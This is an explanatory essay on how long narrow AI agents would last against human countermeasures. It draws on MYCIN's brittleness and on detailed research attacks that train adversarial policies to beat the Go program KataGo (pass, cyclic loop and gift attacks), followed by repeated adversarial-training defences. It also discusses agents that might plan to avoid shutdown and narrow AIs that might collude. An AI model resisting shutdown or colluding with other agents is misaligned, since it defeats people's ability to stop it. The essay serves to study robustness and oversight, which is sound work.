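# How long narrow AI agents last against human countermeasures

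## The claim that people can outlast a narrow agent

A narrow agent is a system that pursues a goal through its own actions in one domain and has little usable knowledge outside it. Examples include programs that play Go and bots that bid in online auctions. General-purpose systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, handle a wide range of tasks, including many they were not specifically trained for. Most fears of losing control of AI concern general systems. Narrow agents cause less alarm, partly because of a recurring argument in debates about AI risk that people know a great deal these agents do not, and would use that knowledge to quickly stop one that turned harmful.

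The claim is surely right for some agents. A chess program, for example, cannot stop someone who can reach the power switch from turning it off. It is much less clear how far the claim extends beyond such cases, how long "not long" is, and whether the damage the agent does in the meantime matters more than people's eventual victory.

### The terms

Suppose a trader trains a bidding bot on thousands of past auctions to buy used cameras cheaply, and it beats every human bidder.

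*World knowledge* is knowledge of how things work beyond the agent's own task, including what people can do to stop the agent. The bot has almost no world knowledge. It has no representation of the auction house's staff, the bank that holds the trader's money or the cable that powers the server.

An agent is *brittle* if it fails sharply when conditions leave the range it was built or trained for, however strong it is inside that range. For example, if an auction site switches its prices from dollars to yen, a bot that bids on cameras may misjudge every camera on the site and keep bidding.

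A *countermeasure* is anything people do to defeat, disable or remove an agent once they know about it. For example, the auction house could suspend the bot's account, or a dishonest seller could list worthless cameras in a way that makes the bot overpay.

*Persistence* is how long an agent keeps operating after people begin to oppose it. If staff notice a bot at nine and shut it out at noon, its persistence is three hours. Time before anyone opposed the agent does not count, so an agent with very short persistence may already have been doing damage for months.

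A brittle agent may do very well at its own task but fail just outside it, while a weak agent does badly at the task itself. A beginner at chess is weak but hardly brittle. She loses nearly every game, but if someone hands her a board with nine columns, she will ask what is going on. Go programs that play better than any human have lost to weak opponents. A high score on the task is therefore poor evidence that an agent will keep performing well when somebody changes the conditions.

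### The argument in four premises

Written out, the case for expecting people to win runs as follows.

1. A narrow agent fails when conditions leave the range for which its makers built or trained it.
2. People who oppose the agent can create such conditions.
3. The agent cannot repair itself, so people soon stop it.
4. People can recover from the harm the agent does before they stop it.

Strong agents that fail abruptly after a change a person would barely notice are evidence for premise 1. If an agent only gets somewhat worse, that is evidence against the premise, because the agent may still win. A single dramatic failure is weak evidence, since every system fails under some conditions. Failures are stronger evidence when they occur close to ordinary conditions and persist after developers train the agent against them.

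Premise 2 requires that people can both find a weakness in the agent and use it. Knowing that a drone cannot fly in hail, for example, is of little help on a clear day. Good evidence would show opponents finding a weakness with the access, time and money that real defenders have, and then deliberately exploiting it. If only people with a private copy of the agent and a great deal of computing power can find the weakness, the premise holds in the laboratory but may not hold elsewhere.

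Premise 3 combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. An agent that cannot repair itself may have an operator, a person or group that runs, repairs or updates it while others oppose it. An agent with no operator may still run for years if nobody removes the last copies. The closest thing to a direct measurement is how long malware survives once defenders know of it. This is evidence by analogy, since most malware is fixed code that involves no learning. We can learn from it how fast people remove unwanted software, but very little about how learned agents fail.

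Premise 4 depends heavily on what the agent controls. Financial losses that a court can order someone to repay support the premise, while deaths count against it, however briefly the agent ran. The word "soon" in premise 3 is also meaningful only relative to how fast the agent does harm. Three hours is quick for a bot that buys cameras but very slow for one that operates the valves of a chemical plant.

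Another argument for the conclusion does not depend on brittleness. Suspending an account works just as well on a robust bidding bot as on a brittle one. Counting a suspended account or a cut power cable as a "condition outside the agent's range" would make premise 1 trivially true of every machine, including general ones. People succeed in these cases because they can reach the switch, and the agent neither foresees this nor has any action available to prevent it. Evidence that some narrow agents are robust would therefore weaken the four-step argument without proving that people lose.

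### MYCIN and the cholera patient

The old observation that a program can be expert and helpless at once comes from work on expert systems, which hold a human specialist's knowledge of a field, often as rules, and apply it to cases. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the computer scientist John McCarthy called these programs brittle. He meant that they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers first had in mind, and that they usually did not recognise their own limitations.

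McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN asked the physician about the patient's age and sex, the symptoms, the suspected organisms and the laboratory results, and then recommended a course of antibiotics. Each of its rules paired a pattern with an action, which the program carried out when the pattern matched the facts entered so far. McCarthy reports that when people used MYCIN as its designers intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and level with experts in bacterial diseases.

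McCarthy then describes what happens if someone tells MYCIN that the patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines. The program recommends only two weeks of tetracycline. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before that. In the part of the lecture headed *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy explains that the damaged intestines keep losing fluid while the antibiotic works, and this fluid loss is likely to kill the patient. MYCIN did not predict what a treatment would do to a patient. Its variables covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals or death.

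MYCIN was safer with bacteria that its rules didn't cover at all. Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, so a user who typed in the new organism got the reply "unrecognized response". A program that stops when a case is outside its range does little damage. The cholera case was worse because MYCIN gave advice that looked normal, with no sign that the case was unusual.

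The physician in McCarthy's example wants MYCIN to work, and McCarthy expects him to see that the diarrhoea needs treating and to look elsewhere for how to treat it. Asked about this after the lecture, in an exchange printed under *Common Sense Reasoning*, McCarthy answered that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. People trying to outlast a harmful agent instead look for cases it handles badly, as MYCIN did the cholera case, and then make them happen. MYCIN also only gave advice, so it was not an agent in the sense defined above and provides no evidence on persistence. The example supports premise 1 but leaves the rest open.

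McCarthy came close to the adversarial question once, in a set of working notes titled *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983). He wondered whether MYCIN might be as weak as a Go program by John Ryder, which looked all right against reasonable play but "can be led into absurdity". In the published lecture, he said that a program that must compete with people needs to represent their knowledge, goals, intentions and abilities. This is roughly the world knowledge that a narrow agent lacks. But McCarthy also granted that the chess programs of his day were useful without common sense, and chess programs compete with people. They can probably manage without a model of their opponent because the rules of chess limit what the opponent may do. Someone who wants to stop a harmful agent is not restricted in this way.

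The notes also discuss correcting programs. In March 1983, MYCIN would accept amniotic fluid as a suspected site of infection in a patient already recorded as male. McCarthy thought the bug was harmless, since the user would know better, and easy to fix for anyone who understood the program. But someone had to read the code and change the rules, because nobody could simply tell MYCIN that only pregnant women have amniotic fluid. He called changing programs "education by brain surgery". Programs that learned from experience already existed, but they had a different limit. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could tune its own numerical parameters, but no setting of them would produce certain kinds of good play. Modern neural networks learn far more than Samuel's program could, so premise 3 needs fresh evidence for them. Still, as McCarthy argued, a program can learn a correction only if it has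 some way to represent it.

### What proposals to permit narrow AI assume

The claim matters in practice because some proposals would restrict general AI but allow narrow AI. If people could not stop a harmful narrow agent in time, allowing narrow AI would be much less safe than it sounds.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre gives a detailed version of this claim. Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, sees the worst danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to put a hard cap on the computation that goes into any AI model, starting at 10<sup>27</sup> floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), and to limit running speed to 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Developers of systems that are high in all three would be strictly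 liable, meaning they would answer for harm even if nobody could show that they were at fault. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that a system is small, weak, narrow, passive, or guaranteed to be safe and controllable.

Narrow systems would still be regulated under this scheme. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would stay under the regulation that already covers it. The developer of a system strong in two of the three properties would have to register before training it. Before release, the developer would also need independent audits and an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below a set level. Aguirre adds that an expert virology system should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. The computation cap would hardly affect narrow AI. By his figures, AlphaFold,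 which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. That is about one five-millionth of the cap.

Aguirre tolerates narrow AI because it is predictable, and he never argues that people can outlast a narrow agent. A chess program may make moves that no human could foresee, but it will not generally do anything except play chess. This is reassuring if the worry is that an agent will stray from its task, but less reassuring if the task is itself harmful or becomes harmful through misuse. In those cases, the fallback has to be that people can shut the agent down. Aguirre notes that superhuman narrow systems may have exploitable weaknesses because they are narrow, but he treats this as a defect to engineer around. One remedy he mentions is to spend half of a computing budget on general training and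 half on a speciality, which would produce superhuman skill in one field and near-human general intelligence. Such a system would have plenty of world knowledge, so the argument that people can outlast narrow agents would no longer apply to it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) comes closer to the claim. It says developers might operate narrow agents safely if limits on the agents' capabilities keep the risk of losing control small enough, and that they can reduce the risk further by restricting an agent's actions, for instance to driving a car. The argument depends on whether capability limits do keep the risk that small, and the four premises are one attempt to show that they do. The paper also warns that narrow AIs could collude, which would be a problem for the argument because several agents working together might cover gaps that each has alone.

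A much bolder claim appears in *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. The forum's index of entries for an essay prize, LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), lists it under the username AnthonyRepetto with a score of one point. The post is hardly influential, but it states the argument plainly. Developers normally freeze a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, when they deploy it. A frozen network forms no new memories, so the author argues that it cannot tell which steps of a plan it has already completed, and therefore can neither carry out a plan in several stages nor form a strategy to keep people from turning it off. He thinks freezing removes only the danger of takeover, and he still expects "immense risks" from narrow AI through poor alignment (systems whose aims differ from what people want) and misuse.

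This argument depends on the agent's weights being frozen, not on the agent being narrow. By the same reasoning, a general model with frozen weights would be just as safe, and a narrow agent that kept learning after deployment would not be. Frozen weights also don't prevent an agent from having plans. A network can keep track of a plan without changing its weights if the software around it stores a record of what it has done and feeds that record back in as input. Aguirre describes systems with the parts for this: models that write and edit documents, run programs, and pass their output to other copies of themselves, and a research assistant from OpenAI that works through tasks in many steps.

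Even a Go program with frozen weights can follow a plan over fifty moves, because the positions of the stones show how far the plan has got. The same program does nothing to resist being switched off, because the switch isn't among its inputs and no legal move affects it. This protection depends on the limits of the program's inputs and actions, so its makers could remove it without changing the weights, by connecting the network to more of the world.

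## How a weak opponent beats a superhuman Go program

Go provides the best-documented case of a strong narrow agent failing abruptly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. Their program loses to beginners, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays better than any human. This result bears directly on premise 1, that narrow agents fail outside their range, and partly on premise 2, that opponents can push them there.

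### The rules of Go that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, meaning it can't be captured. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but a stone placed in one has no liberties (adjacent empty points) and captures nothing while the other eye is open. Players call a group dead if it cannot avoid capture, even while its stones are still on the board.

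A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts the points it occupies or surrounds, and White gets a bonus for moving second (6.5 points in these experiments). Before counting, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. Programs playing each other need an automatic rule instead. This difference matters for the first of the two attacks below.

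### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu released KataGo in 2019. Its neural network takes a board position and gives two main outputs. The policy assigns a probability to each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning. KataGo can choose moves from the policy alone, but it normally uses the network to guide a tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move.

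The search adds one position to the tree at a time. It starts from the current position and walks down through moves it has already considered. At each of KataGo's own turns along the way, it takes the move *c* with the highest score:

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions searched after move *c*, and P(c) is the policy's probability for the move. N counts the positions in the tree from the current point down, n(c) counts those from *c* down, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has barely examined. At the opponent's turns, the search uses the mirror image of this formula and takes the move that looks worst for KataGo. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the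 averages above it. Each walk is one *visit*, and after the last one KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

KataGo gets stronger with more search visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays like a weak professional with no search and passes the best humans at around 128 visits. At 512 visits, they estimate it is more than 600 rating points above the top-ranked player, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 97% of games. These estimates are rough because they depend on linking results from several programs, but the margin is large.

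KataGo learned from tens of millions of games against itself. Training pushed its policy towards the moves that its search preferred, and its value estimates towards the actual results of the games. The network therefore had little training on positions that don't usually arise when KataGo plays itself.

### Training an opponent for one victim

An *adversarial policy* is a strategy trained to make one particular agent, the *victim*, fail. During a game, the adversary here can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

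The weak opponent has an advantage in training. Wang and colleagues assumed that it can feed any position into the victim's network and read the outputs, without seeing the weights, and that the victim never changes. Both assumptions hold for anyone who runs their own copy of a published Go program.

The researchers kept most of KataGo's training method but replaced self-play with *victim-play*, in which the adversary repeatedly plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because learning from the victim's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

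The adversary's search also had to change. In self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which works because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's network is a poor guide to whether a different program will fall into a trap. So whenever the search reaches a position where the victim is to move, it samples a reply from the victim's network's policy. This perfectly predicts a victim that plays without search but underestimates one that searches. The researchers also built a version that runs the victim's full search at each of these positions, which is more accurate but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits.

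The adversary began with random weights. It would have learned little from losing every game to the strongest version of KataGo, so the researchers trained it against a series of progressively stronger versions, which KataGo's developers publish from its whole training history. The adversary started against an early version and moved to the next once it won more than half of its games. The researchers trained two adversaries this way. The first faced only versions without search. The second, after reaching the strongest version, faced it with increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

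### The pass attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against the strongest version of KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

*Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, the team's summary for general readers, explains the adversary's method, which looks absurd to a Go player. The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board. It scatters a few stones in KataGo's area, which a human player would call dead, and then passes. KataGo passes too, and the game ends. Under the automatic scoring rule, an empty region counts for a player only if it borders no stones of the other colour. KataGo's huge area touches the adversary's stray stones, so it counts for neither player, and the adversary wins with its corner.

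KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last stone in each of these games, its value output gave it a more than 99.5% chance of winning. On average, the network predicted a win by about 134 points when KataGo was one pass away from losing by 86 points.

Some Go players objected that this was not a real exploit, because human players would have removed the stray stones and given KataGo the win. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how well KataGo understands Go as people play it. But Wang and colleagues point out that they used rules KataGo had trained on and switched off its optional features for human-style play. KataGo receives the current rules as an input, and it still passed when passing would lose the game.

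The attack has other limits. When KataGo used just 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to about 15%. A version of the adversary that simulated KataGo's search won 88% of games when KataGo had 8 visits, but only 8% when it had 16. The researchers also wrote a simple patch that stops KataGo from passing while it has legal moves outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

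### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. In the discussion below *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, one of them recalls that the team doubted the method would work again and considered cancelling the run. They left it going because they had idle processors, and the win rate jumped a few days later.

The new adversary wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed loop. An expert on the team analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so poorly that KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passed 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the adversary started a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead, and KataGo's stones came to encircle it. From move 74, the adversary slowly built a second ring outside KataGo's. At any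 point before move 189, KataGo could have saved its loop with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere until the group could no longer be saved.

In games like this, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary, which used 600 visits per move, against several settings of KataGo's strongest network:

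| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last row covers only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

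Training this adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on a single V100, a graphics processor common in AI research. That is 14.0% of the computing the researchers estimated was used to train KataGo. The true share is probably lower, because they meant the KataGo estimate as a minimum. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of the KataGo estimate, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

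More search helps KataGo avoid some of the adversary's traps, but not all of them. The team took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The final adversary sets traps in which the fatal mistake comes more moves before the capture. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

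The reason KataGo misjudges loops is not settled. Wu hypothesizes that information about a group's liberties travels through the network from stone to stone and, in a loop, returns to its starting point without the network detecting this. The network would then count the same liberties repeatedly and judge a group in danger to be very safe. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* gives a similar account and is more than 70% confident in it. On this view, simple counting works in over 99.9% of positions, so training rarely penalizes the error and the network never learns a more correct method.

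One test supports the idea that the loop itself causes the error. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the loop but barely changed the score or the best moves. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

### Other programs and human players

The researchers also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the adversary was predicting its opponent's replies with KataGo's network rather than the opponent's own.

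People did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, a page of game records on the project's website, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot on a popular Go server. In the fifteenth, he captured the loop but lost because the bot had enough points elsewhere. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top human beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move too, and other players have since used the attack against other programs.

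So a person can exploit the weakness with a plan they can understand, remember and adapt. They do not need an exact sequence of moves that only a machine could find.

The cyclic adversary plays Go badly. Another member of the team, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and beat the earlier pass adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The team also put the cyclic adversary on a public server for a month, where it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice level, after more than 2,300 games. These games were slightly unfair to the adversary, because it predicted moves as if its human opponents were KataGo. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have changed much, since the adversary also does poorly against some older versions of KataGo.

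These losses show that the adversary did not beat KataGo by being a stronger Go player. The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would beat the novice.

### Exploitability and its lower bound

Game theory has a measure of how badly an agent can lose. *Exploitability* is how much an agent loses to the best possible opponent, compared with perfect play. Take a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and score a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Let u(b, π) be the average result for an opponent *b* against an agent π, and let *v* be the opponent's average result if both sides play perfectly. The exploitability of π is then

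e(π) = max<sub>b</sub> u(b, π) − v

where the maximum runs over every possible strategy *b*. If the players draw colours at random, neither side has an advantage and *v* is 0. A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, and an agent that some opponent can beat every time has an exploitability of 1.

Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, which has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions. What researchers can do is train one opponent *a* and measure its result. Since *a* is only one of the strategies in the maximum, it cannot do better than the best of them:

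e(π) ≥ u(a, π) − v

A trained adversary's results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary won 973 of 1,000 games and lost 27, so the exploitability is at least about 0.95 (0.973 − 0.027). At 10 million visits, the bound is only 0.44. The lower figure doesn't prove that KataGo is less exploitable with more search, because an adversary trained against that much search might win more often.

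For the same reason, a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched KataGo, which gives a useless bound of −1 and could have been taken as evidence that the patch worked. The cyclic adversary then won every game against the same program playing without search.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) had proposed estimating exploitability in this way, using a trained opponent to approximate the best possible one. They applied the method to a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose method KataGo builds on. Wang and colleagues report that this attack won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. They could only guess that the copy's strength was somewhere between that of the top 300 human players and slightly superhuman.

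The result is evidence of brittleness because such a weak player can beat KataGo with only a fraction of the training KataGo had. High exploitability alone is not surprising, since a perfect opponent would presumably beat KataGo, and every human champion, nearly every time.

### How far the result carries over to a harmful agent

This result supports Premise 1. KataGo failed completely on an ordinary board, under familiar rules, after a sequence of legal moves.

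The support for premise 2 is weaker, because the researchers had advantages that people opposing a harmful agent may lack. They could query KataGo's network and play against it as often as they liked, and the cyclic adversary needed about a million games. Each loss used only computing time. KataGo also did not change during the research, although its developers have since tried to train the weakness away, with mixed success. Someone opposing a privately owned trading agent might see only its trades, lose money on every experiment, and find that its operator had updated it by the next morning.

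But these advantages matter much less once somebody has found a weakness. Pelrine needed only game records, and he beat Leela Zero even though the team had never trained an adversary against it. Opponents of a secret agent might find a weakness in a public one and use it against both, if the two are similar enough. The Go programs were similar enough because their makers had all used much the same method.

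This weakness also took a long time to find. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for sparring and analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness. Most wanted to learn from KataGo and had no reason to look for its flaws, so we can't infer from the delay how long a determined search would take. But the delay is a reason not to assume that a fatal weakness will be obvious to people who deal with an agent every day.

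The experiments did not measure persistence. Losing a game does not stop a Go program, and after 14 defeats JBXKata005 could start the next game as before. Losing at the task would stop some agents, such as a bidding bot that opponents can trick into overpaying until it runs out of money. An agent that does harm whether or not it wins would have to be stopped in some other way.

The experiments also do not show what happens to an agent because it lacks world knowledge. MYCIN's advice on cholera failed because the program had no representation of a patient dying. KataGo's search had the whole board and the exact rules, which was all the information it needed to detect the danger. It lacked sound judgement of a rare shape, which is knowledge about Go. The pass adversary's network, which also has no knowledge outside Go, predicted the results of its games against KataGo almost perfectly. Perhaps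 people see the danger to a loop because they know in general that counting round a circle counts things twice, but no one tested this.

The attackers also won while following the rules of Go. People who are free to close an agent's account or cut its power should have an easier time, at least against an agent they can reach.

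## What happens when the Go program is repaired

After the cyclic attack became known, KataGo's developers began training new versions against it. According to Premise 3, a narrow agent cannot repair itself, so people soon stop it. KataGo cannot repair itself either, but its operators can repair it, and researchers have measured how much those repairs help.

A repair may stop one kind of attack but not another. A *fixed attack* is one that opponents developed before the repair and do not change afterwards. An *adaptive attack* is one that they develop against the repaired version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of defending a Go program against both kinds. The attackers had the same access to their victims as in the earlier experiments. They usually further trained an adversary from an earlier attack, which takes much less computation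 than starting from random weights.

### Training on hand-made positions

The dangerous loops rarely come up in the games that KataGo plays against itself. In December 2022, its developers set 0.08% of these games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Online players later found other forms of the loop, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Training a program on cases that make it fail is called *adversarial training*.

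The repair worked well against the original attack. A commenter under *Go has been un-solved* reported that after two months, KataGo's predictions had changed dramatically in many of the positions involved. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website of the team that found the attack, reports that a network from May 2023, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games. The unrepaired program had lost every game at that setting.

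Each time, however, the researchers retrained their adversary and won again:

| KataGo network | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unrepaired | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
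| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

All of these settings are superhuman. By the researchers' estimate, the December 2023 network passes the best humans at just 64 visits.

Tseng and colleagues write in their summary that the first defence cut the original attack's win rate to 0%, and that retraining the adversary with 8% of the computing used for the defence brought its win rate back to 92%. They don't say how much KataGo searched in the games behind the 92% figure, and the table shows that the adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more. The 8% also seems to compare the adversary's whole training with KataGo's whole training, not with the computing used for the repair. Turning the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network into one that beat the May 2024 network took 293 days on a V100, under 1% of the 41,511 days used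 to train the network it beat. The adversary was still improving when the researchers stopped.

The repair made the attack harder for a person to carry out. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the unrepaired program by hand, needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the new cyclic attacks against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He succeeded only after he also threatened to capture other stones, which drew KataGo away from defending its loop. But when he copied the attack that was designed for the May 2024 network and builds a bigger loop, he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third try.

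The May 2024 network appears to be the latest one attacked in a published test. KataGo began releasing a larger and stronger type of network that same month, but Tseng and colleagues left it out because supporting it would have taken extra engineering work. It is an open question whether today's KataGo still loses to a retrained adversary.

### The gift attack

The gift attack is distinct from the loop and exploits a rule against repeating an earlier position of the whole board, which prevents endless games. KataGo adds a stone to one that the adversary can already capture, and the adversary takes both. Taking one stone back would restore the board as it was before the gift, so the rule forbids KataGo from doing so. The adversary uses the delay to give a dead group a second eye, so the group lives.

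This is an odd mistake for KataGo, which trained under the rule and receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. The gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this did no harm, and it kept making similar offers. The one at move 344 revived a large dead group. Another at move 366 revived another large dead group on the left side of the board, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

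More search helps much more against the gift attack than against the cyclic attack. The disaster always comes a small, fixed number of moves after the gift, so a program that searches a little further can find it. In a cyclic attack, the fatal mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. The gift adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo has more than about 1,024 visits. Pelrine managed the gift attack only when KataGo used one visit per move, and failed at 256 and 512.

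KataGo's developer thinks this weakness probably existed before the repair. He found that older networks misjudge the same positions. The gift adversary won no games against the unrepaired 2022 network, but he thinks this is probably because it had specialised in one network. If he is right, nobody noticed the flaw until the researchers chose to start their search from an early adversary that had not yet learned to build loops.

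In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% over 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3%. The attack with the bigger loop then beat the retrained network.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers may have trained against too few attacks. To test this, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained a victim and an adversary for nine rounds, starting with the unrepaired 2022 network and the adversary that beat it. In each round, they first trained the victim, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze the new victim and trained the adversary to beat it.

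Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained on, and it usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. The training only slightly reduced the victims' overall strength. At 4,096 visits, the ninth victim was about 107 rating points weaker than the original network but still far stronger than any human.

The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it, including all the earlier rounds, took 26% as much computing as training the victim. The contest ended on the attacker's turn, and one more round of defence would probably have stopped this adversary too. The victim would then have looked safe until somebody trained another adversary.

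For a fairer test of the defence, the researchers trained an attacker that had taken no part in the nine rounds, starting from the same early adversary that had led to the gift attack. It again learned to capture loops of KataGo's stones, this time while leaving many of its own stones where KataGo could have captured them immediately. The trap relies on a *bamboo joint*, two pairs of stones with a gap between them, normally a safe way to connect a group. When the adversary threatens to cut the joint, KataGo fills the gap. This takes away an empty point the group needed to survive, and the adversary captures the whole loop on the next move.

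This new adversary used less than 5% as much computing as the victim had, and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another fresh adversary won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. So the nine rounds gave KataGo some protection when it searches deeply, though how much is hard to judge. Both new adversaries had stopped improving when their training ended, but the original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred V100 days before it suddenly started to win. The ninth adversary's 42% win rate shows that deep search did not stop every attack.

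A person would hardly notice the differences between these loops, which are mostly in the shape of the adversary's small group inside the ring. The usual defence is to capture that group before the adversary captures the ring, and an amateur who has learned this can defend against nearly all the cyclic attacks. The Go programs seem to have learned to recognise particular shapes instead of the general danger, so a modest change of shape was enough to beat them again.

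### A different kind of network

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*. KataGo and the other programs that lost to the cyclic attack use convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbouring patches. A loop can be much larger than a patch. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might evaluate a loop correctly. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, gives this as the reason for trying one.

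The researchers trained the first vision transformer to play Go at a professional level. They estimated that it matched the best humans at 32,768 visits per move and surpassed them at 65,536. The project's page *Vision transformer* describes three games it played against professionals. The program beat Yilun Yang, then lost to Ryan Li after mishandling a notoriously complicated opening in one corner. Li agreed to avoid that opening in a second game, which the program won.

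The original cyclic adversary had never played against a transformer, yet it won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits, and found this the easiest of the attacks to carry out.

On a small 11 × 11 board, the researchers built a winning position for Black that contained a loop. With 512 visits of search, the transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was about right. The type of network is therefore not the main cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is. When a program plays only against a copy of itself, little pushes it to explore strategies that neither copy uses.

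This attack took a lot of compute relative to its target. The transformer had only 563 V100 days of training. The adversary's extra training took 409 V100 days, and all of its training together took more than four times as much compute as the transformer's. The experiment is good evidence that the weakness is widespread, but weak evidence that attackers can always win with little compute.

Mixing the two kinds of network does not seem to remove the weakness either. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid called ResTNet against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe ResTNet as more robust than an ordinary network but still vulnerable. The test probably overstates the hybrid's robustness because the original adversary is a fixed attack.

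### What each side pays

In the nine-round contest, training the adversaries to find attacks took 5,114 V100 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 it took to train the victims to stop them.

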